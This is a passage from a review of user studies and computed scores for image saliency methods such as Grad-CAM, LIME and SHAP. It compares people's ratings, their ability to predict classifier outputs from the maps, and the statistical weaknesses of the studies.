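| Grad-CAM++ | – | 3.73 | 2.20 | 4.38 |

Ten of the 13 methods scored between 3.61 and 3.86 for ease of understanding. LIME is clearly last on this network, but not on the other two, ViT-B (a transformer) and CLIP (which matches images with text).

| Easy to understand | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP | Average |
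|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.50 | 3.58 | 3.55 | 3.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.67 | 3.41 | 3.30 | 3.46 |
| LIME | 3.21 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.37 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on one network and last on another. FullGrad, the best method on ResNet50, falls to 3.16 on ViT-B. Kazmierczak and colleagues say that clear differences between methods are hard to find because so much depends on the network.

They also report that LIME and SHAP were often among the annotators' favourites, which seems to contradict LIME's last place on ResNet50. They base this on how often each method appeared in an annotator's top 12. If the 12 come from the 20 methods, each list includes more than half of them, so a method that does moderately well everywhere can appear often without ever being the best.

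### Whether the raters agreed, and on what

Kazmierczak and colleagues measured agreement between raters with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises large differences more than small ones. Raters agreed least about readability, with a kappa of 0.73 for ease of understanding, the lowest of the six values. Kappa for matching one's own explanation was 0.85.

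These values are also too high, because each rater's own answer helps determine the most common answer it is compared with. Five people who picked answers at random would each match the most common answer about 46% of the time, rather than 20%. Comparing each rater with the other four would give a fairer figure.

A more serious problem is that the questions may not have measured different things. In the 45 combinations with both figures, the average ratings for trust and for matching one's own explanation never differ by more than 0.02. Ratings for ease of understanding are higher on average but put the methods in the same order. For the 12 methods with complete figures on ResNet50, the two rankings match except for a tie at the top.

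Maps that match expectations may really be easier to understand. But the same people answered the first four questions together while looking at the same picture, so a good impression on one question could easily carry over to the next. Giving each question to a different group of raters would show how much of the similarity comes from this carryover.

### Ratings and computed scores

Computed simplicity assumes that concentrated maps are easier to read. PASTA can be used to test this assumption because Kazmierczak and colleagues also calculated several scores for the image maps. The table gives Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves, followed by Spearman's.

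| Computed score | Easy to understand | Matches own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (Gini index) | −0.080, −0.075 | −0.137, −0.134 |
| Maximum sensitivity, uniform noise | −0.164, −0.193 | −0.262, −0.326 |
| Maximum sensitivity, Gaussian noise | −0.175, −0.188 | −0.250, −0.301 |
| Faithfulness, ROAD fill | 0.035, 0.003 | 0.029, −0.047 |
| Faithfulness, black patches | 0.079, 0.065 | 0.111, 0.077 |

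Contrary to the assumption, sparser maps were, if anything, slightly harder to understand. The correlation was −0.08, so sparseness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. The *p*-value is tiny because there were so many ratings, but the correlation is too weak to predict which map a person will find readable.

Stability is linked somewhat more strongly to ratings, with steadier maps rated higher. Part of this link probably comes from differences between the networks. Grad-CAM's maximum sensitivity was 0.92 on ResNet50 and 1.65 on ViT-B, and raters preferred its ResNet50 maps, possibly for reasons other than stability. Calculating the correlation within each network would remove the effect of these differences.

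The near-zero correlations with faithfulness are harder to interpret. People may be unable to tell whether a map is faithful, which is plausible because they have no access to the classifier. But faithfulness scores are also inconsistent with one another and can be high for random noise, so a low correlation with one of them is weak evidence that people can't judge faithfulness.

### Ratings of consistency

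In the fifth and sixth PASTA questions, people judge input stability by eye. When the prediction stayed the same on ResNet50, they rated LIME's maps as changing most (3.78) and Grad-CAM's as changing much less (2.22). When the prediction changed, both methods' maps changed a lot. The two ratings differ by 2.43 points for Grad-CAM, 2.06 for SHAP and 0.73 for LIME, so a change in LIME's map is a poor sign that the prediction has changed. However, the strong alterations to the images would probably have changed the maps somewhat even with the same prediction, so these differences don't measure the effect of the prediction alone.

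People's ratings put Grad-CAM and LIME in the same order as FASS, the benchmark of rotated, brightened and noisy photographs. People can also see when a map has merely moved with the object, which the FASS formulas don't detect.

The computed measure gave a very different result. LIME had the second-lowest maximum sensitivity on ResNet50, 0.49, which would make it one of the most stable methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues did not normalise the measure, so LIME may look stable only because its values are small. The computed measure also used noise to alter the images, whereas the raters saw changes such as blurring, cropping and dimming.

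In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) asked people how similar the maps were for images of the same class. The participants knew about machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods. They saw five photographs of one bird species with the maps for a VGG-16 classifier, and rated how strongly they agreed that the maps focused on the same or similar parts of the bird.

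FullGrad scored highest of the nine methods, with 4.51 out of 5, and 61% of the answers about it were "strongly agree". Six methods, including GradientSHAP with 3.90, scored between 3.71 and 3.92. DeepLIFT scored 3.36, and Grad-CAM was last with 3.22. The study did not include LIME.

A high consistency rating is good only if the classifier uses the same part of the bird each time. It may use the beak when the bird is in profile and the wing when it flies, and a faithful map would then get a low rating. A map that covered the whole bird in every photograph would get a high rating without showing which part mattered. The study lacks a control, which could be a set of maps from a network with random weights or just the outline of each bird.

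### Clinicians and chest scans

In *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. The clinicians saw maps for one classifier that detects pneumonia on X-rays and another that detects COVID-19 on CT scans. Nineteen preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. If the two methods were equally popular, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

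Ihongbe and colleagues left SHAP out of their survey of clinicians because Grad-CAM and LIME gave more stable and accurate maps in their first experiments. That may have been a sensible choice, but the survey therefore provides no evidence about what clinicians think of SHAP.

The gap between the methods is much smaller in separate ratings than in a direct choice, which can turn a slight preference into a large majority. Twenty-two clinicians gave Grad-CAM at least 3 out of 5 for comprehensibility, and 20 did the same for LIME, based on the paper's count of low scores. The paper also reports that five gave Grad-CAM less than 3, which would bring the total to 27 people.

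Although Grad-CAM won, thirteen clinicians said that its colours made the scans harder to read, and only three disagreed. Some mentioned colour blindness. LIME's display greyed out everything except the most important regions, and clinicians worried about losing essential details of the scan. Both complaints come from how the maps were displayed rather than from the methods themselves, since LIME's coefficients can also colour a heatmap and a threshold can turn Grad-CAM's map into a mask.

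### Endoscopy and CIU

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME and KernelSHAP with Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) on images from a capsule that films the gut. CIU varies one feature, such as a superpixel, and keeps the rest the same. The feature's importance is the range of outputs this produces divided by the full possible range. Its utility is the position of the actual output within the range produced. If altering a patch moves the probability of bleeding between 0.3 and 0.9, and the actual probability is 0.8, the importance is 0.6 and the utility is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.6, or 0.83.

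Sixty people without medical training took part, 20 for each method. They judged whether 16 images showed bleeding, first without maps and then with them.

| Average result | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (0 to 5) | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Minutes for the whole study | 15.6 | 23.2 | 16.3 |
| Correct diagnoses without maps (of 16) | 13.95 | 14.05 | 14.30 |
| Correct diagnoses with maps (of 16) | 14.15 | 13.40 | 14.90 |
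| Maps correctly judged right or wrong (of 12) | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |

None of the changes in diagnosis was statistically significant, and people had little room to improve on 14 out of 16. They also saw the same images twice, so any gain could have come from practice. SHAP's users were more satisfied than LIME's, but they took about 50% longer and made slightly worse diagnoses with the maps than without, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring whether people can use a map.

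The methods also displayed their results differently. LIME and CIU drew yellow outlines around patches that supported the prediction, while SHAP coloured patches green or red for both possible classes. LIME could outline up to ten patches, whereas CIU selected patches using a threshold. This difference in selection alone could explain why people found LIME's maps less precise.

According to *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024), CIU was invented by Kary Främling, who also co-wrote the endoscopy study. Methods commonly do well in studies by their own developers. The new method in *ShapBPT* ranked first in that paper's survey, which the paper describes as small and preliminary. The 20 users in the study by Hryniewska and colleagues rated LIMEcraft, the researchers' tool for choosing superpixels by hand, above ordinary LIME on every question. These results may still be right,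 but developers know best how to present their own method and can easily leave an unfavourable survey out of a paper.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, three of five gastroenterologists were positive about Grad-CAM, one was mixed and one was negative. Several warned that more detailed heatmaps could be a barrier in the clinic, one valued the extra detail, and one preferred no explanations.

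### How the display changes what people see

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, kept the explanation method fixed to test the effect of how a map is drawn. They showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50, using one of three displays for each person: a mask showing only the region above a threshold, contour lines, or a heatmap. Each trial showed one map in nine versions with different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold, and participants selected every version that captured the object well.

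The maps were deliberately imperfect. Some covered most of the object but extended far beyond it. Others lay mostly inside the object but missed most of it, and the rest partly overlapped it. On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map was too large and 2.41 when it was too small. The preference for large maps was stronger with heatmaps and contours than with masks.

Better overlap with the object also raised acceptance more for some displays than for others. When the IoU rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more versions of the contours and 0.80 more of the heatmap, but only 0.44 more of the mask. Zhao and colleagues suggest that viewers ignore the dim areas of a heatmap, whereas a mask gives every marked pixel the same weight.

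People forgive maps that cover more than the object, which could explain part of Grad-CAM's popularity. Grad-CAM usually appears as a heatmap with a soft blob that extends beyond the object. LIME usually appears as a mask or outline of a few superpixels, which may leave out half of a dog, for example.

The settings affect people's ratings even within one display. People preferred lower thresholds for maps that were too small and higher ones for maps that were too large. Researchers who choose the threshold after looking at the maps can therefore improve a method's ratings without changing the method.

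### Why the favourite changes from study to study

| Study | Raters | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazmierczak and colleagues, ResNet50 | Trained annotators | Easy to understand | Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues, ViT-B | Trained annotators | Easy to understand | SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM |
| Samuel and colleagues | People who know machine learning | Same part of the bird | GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM |
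| Ihongbe and colleagues | Clinicians | Preferred method | Grad-CAM, LIME |
| Knapič and colleagues | Lay people | Satisfaction | SHAP, LIME |

These results conflict less than they seem to. People rated SHAP higher than LIME wherever the same people or comparable groups rated both. They rated Grad-CAM higher than LIME on the convolutional networks but lower on the transformer. Only the order of Grad-CAM and SHAP changes without an obvious pattern, and in those comparisons people also answered different questions. For example, Grad-CAM's map of one image can be easier to understand even if its maps of five images mark different parts of the bird.

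LIME's poor ratings may be partly due to how its maps were displayed. The clinicians saw them with most of the scan greyed out, and the endoscopy study showed only outlines. PASTA used heatmaps for every method, but LIME's maps had a Gini index of 0.12 on ResNet50, which means the importance was spread almost evenly across the image, so the colours probably covered most of it.

Ratings also depend on what the raters need from an explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a project with tabular data in which developers wanted to understand the model, while clinicians wanted explanations that made medical sense. The two groups could have good reasons to give the same SHAP chart opposite ratings.

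### Ratings reward the expected answer

A faithful map of the dog classifier that relies on grass would probably get a low rating. None of these surveys used a classifier with a known shortcut, so they couldn't test whether raters would accept a correct but surprising map.

In PASTA, raters found Eigen-CAM's maps about as easy to understand as Grad-CAM's on ResNet50 (3.65 and 3.67), even though Eigen-CAM doesn't use the class score. It finds the main pattern of variation in the last layer's feature maps, so it gives the same map of an image for "dog" and "cat". On CLIP, Eigen-CAM's maps matched the raters' own explanations better than any others (3.27, compared with 2.40 for Grad-CAM). The main pattern often corresponds to the most prominent object, which is where people expect the evidence to be.

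Optimising for ratings makes the problem worse. Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict how people would rate a new explanation. Its agreement with the actual ratings was modest, with a kappa of 0.47 for matching the rater's own explanation and 0.24 for ease of understanding. They then replaced the class score that RISE uses to weight each random mask with

*λ* × predicted rating + (1 − *λ*) × class score

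At moderate values of *λ*, the maps marked the object slightly more precisely. At *λ* = 1, the classifier had no influence, and the maps marked invented regions and left out others. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn against this extreme. But the predicted rating also partly shapes the maps at moderate values, and a viewer cannot tell which part comes from it.

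## People's ability to predict the classifier from the maps

Prediction studies measure readability by how well people use the maps rather than how they rate them. Participants see images with their maps, then predict the classifier's output, often on new images. If the maps show that a dog classifier relies on grass, someone who has understood them should expect it to miss a dog on a beach.

Researchers use several versions of the task, and each has a weakness.

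| Task | What it measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result for a new image without seeing its map | Whether people learn rules from the maps | People see only a few examples |
| Judge whether the classifier's label is right | Whether the map helps people find errors | People who know the subject don't need the map |
| Pick the classifier's choice from several maps | Whether the map reveals the output | The map can give the answer away without explaining it |
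| Name the object from the marked regions | Whether people can recognise what the map marks | A faithful map of a shortcut scores badly |

All of them need a comparison with people who see no map, because people often guess correctly without one.

### Predicting results for new images

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG16 network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. For each image, everyone saw 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half also saw saliency maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Those who saw the maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (*p* = 0.045), a difference of less than one image out of 14.

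The network had found the animal in six of the images, missed it in four and reported an animal that wasn't there in four. Someone who always answered "yes, it will find one" would therefore have scored 71%, more than either group. Participants did worst on the misses. Judging by the paper's figures, most of the gain from the maps came from these images, where accuracy rose from about 30% to 44%. This is surprising because Alqaraawi and colleagues considered the maps of missed animals nearly useless.

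The maps also changed what people paid attention to. Parts such as ears and legs made up 84% of the features mentioned by people with maps, compared with 55% for people without them. Those without maps talked more about the background and colours. The shift in attention helps only if the network ignores general properties like these, which a heatmap can't easily show.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger study with 1,150 participants, 723 of whom passed the checks. Each person completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. Any maps appeared only during training. One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out in the photograph, made without the classifier, to test whether an overlay of any kind makes people pay more attention.

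The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

| Maps in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves of two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
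| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Hiding one region at a time | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method for huskies and wolves, where the network relied on snow or grass in the background. A soft blob over the snow is enough to show this. The leaves differ in details such as veins and edges, and for them only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map.

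No method helped people predict the classifier's output for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so a bright patch on the ears of both species doesn't help the viewer choose between them. They found that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. However, this pattern is based on only three pairs of classes, which differ in many other ways.

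### Finding the classifier's mistakes

Heatmaps have done little to help people notice wrong labels. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people images with a ResNet-34's labels and confidence scores, and asked whether each label was right. Most also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. Extremal Perturbation, a heatmap method, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high.

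| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two-thirds of these images had wrong labels, and half of those were adversarial, or altered slightly by a program to fool the network. Results looked better when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the unaltered ImageNet photographs to match how often each kind occurs. People with only the confidence score then reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps did 2 to 4 points better. But those with heatmaps include people who saw the map made without the classifier, so much of the gain may come from having the main object pointed out.

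Nguyen and colleagues dropped SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients after a pilot in which the maps looked too noisy to be useful, so the study has no main results for these methods. This is some evidence that the maps are hard to read, but the leaf experiment shows that people can learn from speckled maps.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three interpretable classifiers in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its map and said whether they believed the prediction. In another, they saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked both the correct class and the class the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for each choice. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM.

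| Result | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Picked the classifier's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

When the classifier misidentified a bird, people picked its choice about twice as often as they would have by chance, so the maps contained information about the output. People were no better than chance at picking the correct species, and they believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions.

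Colin and colleagues object to showing maps during the test, because a map can reveal the classifier's choice without explaining it. Someone could do well in HIVE by always picking the map with the most compact blob. But hiding the maps, as Colin and colleagues do, tests a different skill from the one a radiologist uses when checking a diagnosis with the map on the screen.

People also valued explanations that barely helped them. Across the HIVE studies, participants would choose a classifier without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. They rated their own understanding 3.8 out of 5 before seeing their scores and 3.5 afterward.

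### Guessing the object from its marked parts

*Eye into AI* (Morrison, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50 players of an online game predicted GoogLeNet's classifications better with Grad-CAM than with LIME. Players saw the most important tenth of a photograph, then the next tenth, up to four hints, and guessed the class that GoogLeNet had predicted. After the first hint, 54% of players were right with Grad-CAM and 36% with LIME. With control hints, 6% were right for random superpixels and 8% for regions taken from another photograph's Grad-CAM map.

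Grad-CAM and LIME no longer differed significantly when the analysis included all four hints. LIME was also not significantly better than the borrowed Grad-CAM map in that analysis, perhaps because any large connected area near the middle of a photograph eventually shows the object.

The game used only photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly, so players could predict its answer by recognising the object. Connected regions probably make that easier than separate superpixels do. For the classifier that relies on grass, a faithful map would first reveal a patch of lawn, and hardly anyone would guess its answer, "dog". The result is therefore good evidence that people can recognise what Grad-CAM marks, but it does little to show that they understand the classifier.

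### Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME compared

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) combined ratings, predictions and computed scores in one study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps made by only one method for a ResNet50. Each of the 12 trials showed three photographs from one randomly chosen ImageNet class, with their maps. Participants estimated what percentage of that class's photographs the network classifies correctly, then predicted which of six other photographs it would get right.

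| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |

People's estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM maps than with maps from either other method. For single images, Grad-CAM's only significant lead was over LIME, by about two of the 72 images each person judged. Guided Backpropagation and LIME did not differ significantly on either task. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that Guided Backpropagation would do best.

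Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The confidence intervals make gaps of more than about 0.4 points on the five-point scale between Grad-CAM and the others unlikely, but the study could have missed a smaller preference. Kares and colleagues calculated that they needed 174 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect (*f* = 0.175). The usual formula gives about 320, and with the 166 people in the analysis, the chance of detecting an effect of that size would be only about even. The paper reports a final sample of 168 and doesn't explain why two people are missing from the analysis, but two are too few to matter much.

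The study lacks a group without maps, so it shows that Grad-CAM was better than the other two methods but not that any of the three helped. If the true accuracies were spread evenly between 40% and 100%, someone who answered 70% every time would be off by an average of 15 points, which is less than the 18-point error in the study. Kares and colleagues describe the error rates of 37% to 40% as slightly better than chance. But a standard ResNet50 gets about three-quarters of ImageNet photographs right, so if the six images were a typical sample, always answering "correct" would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

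The display may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Participants saw its colours over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's regions over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's lines on their own. The original photograph appeared above each map, but people still had to match the map to it by eye. Zhao and colleagues found that the way a map is drawn affects whether people think it fits the object. Because satisfaction was similar in all groups, Kares and colleagues suggest that the display had only a small effect, but people can be equally satisfied with displays that help them to different degrees.

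The instructions told participants that a classifier probably works well if its maps mark the animal's distinctive features, and badly if they mark something else. A comprehension question then tested participants on this rule. The study therefore partly measures how easily people can apply the rule to each kind of map, which is a narrower skill than working out for themselves how the network behaves.

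### Which computed scores went with better estimates

Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores, although people predicted the network better with Grad-CAM.

| Score | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 | Higher |
| Deletion | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 | Lower |
| Monotonicity | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 | Higher |
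| Entropy | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 | Lower |
| Sparseness | 0.428 | 0.808 | 0.556 | Lower, according to the paper |
| Average sensitivity | 0.910 | 1.673 | 0.901 | Lower |
| Energy pointing game | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Higher |

Monotonicity measures how closely the values in the map follow the rise in probability as pixels return to the image.

The sparseness row is probably the wrong way round. Kares and colleagues describe the score as counting non-zero values, so that a low number means a concise map. Guided Backpropagation sets many pixels to exactly zero, so by that definition it should have the lowest number, but it has the highest. The software they used, Quantus, appears to calculate a Gini index, which rises as a map becomes more concentrated. The entropy values fit this reading because they rank the three methods in the same order of concentration. Grad-CAM's entropy of 10.49 is close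 to 10.82, the value for a completely even map of 224 by 224 pixels, so its maps can hardly be the most concise.

If the sparseness score is a Gini index, Guided Backpropagation leads on five scores instead of four, and Grad-CAM leads only on insertion. This would widen the gap between the computed scores and people's performance.

The correction also affects the second part of the analysis, in which Kares and colleagues tested whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps scored better. They found 12 significant links and described seven as the opposite of what they expected. Two of those seven involve sparseness and become expected results after the correction, which makes seven expected and five unexpected. The table uses the corrected reading, and a dash means no significant link.

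| Improvement in the score | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher insertion | – | – | Worse estimates |
| Lower deletion | – | Better | Better |
| Higher monotonicity | – | Worse | – |
| Lower entropy | Worse | Better | – |
| Higher sparseness | – | Better | Better |
| Lower sensitivity | Worse | – | Worse |
| Higher energy pointing game | Better | Better | – |

The two simplicity scores for Guided Backpropagation had seemed contradictory but now agree. For this method, people's estimates were better when the maps were more concentrated, while for Grad-CAM they were better when the maps were more spread out.

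None of these links is secure, because the study has only 12 classes. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each score has 12 values, however many people took part. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not between classes, so it greatly overstates the evidence from hundreds of answers about the same 12 sets of maps. With 12 independent values, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

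Differences between classes could easily produce such links. Suppose most people guess about 75% whatever the maps show. Their errors will then be small for classes where the network's true accuracy is near 75% and large for classes it handles badly. Any score that also varies with class difficulty will appear to predict how well people understand the network.

Strangely, more sensitive maps, which change more when the image changes slightly, were associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps let people see how the map reacts to small changes. But participants saw one map per photograph and never an altered version, so they could not have observed this. The size of the effect is also implausible. For Grad-CAM, a rise of 0.06 in sensitivity, from an average of 0.91, would eliminate the average error of 18 points. Sensitivity must have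 varied very little between the classes, and one or two unusual classes could have produced the result.

The link with the energy pointing game is easier to believe, but it may come from the instructions. Maps score higher in that game when they mark the object, and participants had learned from the instructions to judge the network in the same way.

### Studies with SHAP or a group without maps

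The designs of studies from 2025 and 2026 address some of these gaps. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) has separate groups for SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, as well as a group without explanations. It shows all three kinds of map as masked images, which removes much of the display problem. However, recognising facial expressions is a special case, since nearly everyone is already an expert at it.

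*MorphoSHAP* includes the partition version of SHAP. Its 43 participants saw a heatmap and a masked photograph, then chose the object's name from four classes or answered "not sure". Every method revealed the same amount of the photograph, so none could score better by revealing more. But this is the same kind of task as the guessing game, and it measures people's recognition of the object more than their understanding of the classifier.

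*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) adapts the HIVE tasks to compare Grad-CAM with three transformer-based methods for classifying birds. It is, by its own description, a small pilot, and its 33 participants together gave 99 answers per method on each task. If the answers are independent and about half are right, a difference between two methods would have to be about 14 percentage points to be significant. The differences of 2 or 3 points that Kares and colleagues found would be far too small to detect.

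### Whether computed scores can replace user studies

The arguments for replacing user studies are mainly practical. A program can score thousands of maps overnight, and researchers don't have to pay participants or worry about their biases. But cost is a weaker argument than it seems. Colin and colleagues say that testing one more method on one of their tasks costs about $50, and Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study. Designing a task that tests the right thing is harder than paying for the study.

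So far, the scores have been poor substitutes for tests with people. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on each image with three measures of the map's overlap with the object, including IoU. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and from −0.12 to 0.07 in the other cases. Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between people's answers and similar scores, including the energy pointing game. Colin and colleagues found that methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful to people.

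The scores may still be right despite these results, because deletion measures whether the marked pixels affect the output, while people's predictions also depend on whether they can see a pattern in those pixels. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of every number in the network would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. People can predict badly from a faithful map that is hard to read or from a clear map that is false, so neither faithfulness nor clarity alone should be expected to match their performance.

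This argument supports using both kinds of test, but not choosing a method by its computed scores alone. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most. That is risky because pixel-by-pixel deletion gives better scores to scattered maps like those of Guided Backpropagation, and the method had the worst insertion score of the three. On ordinary photographs, its maps also hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

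The links may be weak because the scores don't measure what people want to know. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that existing measures mostly test whether a map shows why the classifier gave one label, not why it chose that label over another. They also say that the measures don't account for the level of detail, such as whether someone wants to know why the answer was "dog" or why it was a particular breed. Their argument fits the fox experiment, where people needed to know what separated two similar species. They propose four new faithfulness scores for such questions, but these are also computed without people, so someone still has to test whether they predict human performance.

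Correlations across images or methods are a weak test of whether better maps help people predict the classifier, because many other things vary too. Deliberately changing the quality of the maps is a better test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives four groups of participants heatmaps that overlap with the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, then measures how well each group predicts the AI's answers. It uses time-series plots rather than photographs, but the same design would work with synthetic images that have a known answer, such as FunnyBirds. If people predicted equally well with 100% and 70% overlap, a method's lead on a correctness score within that range would make no practical difference to them.
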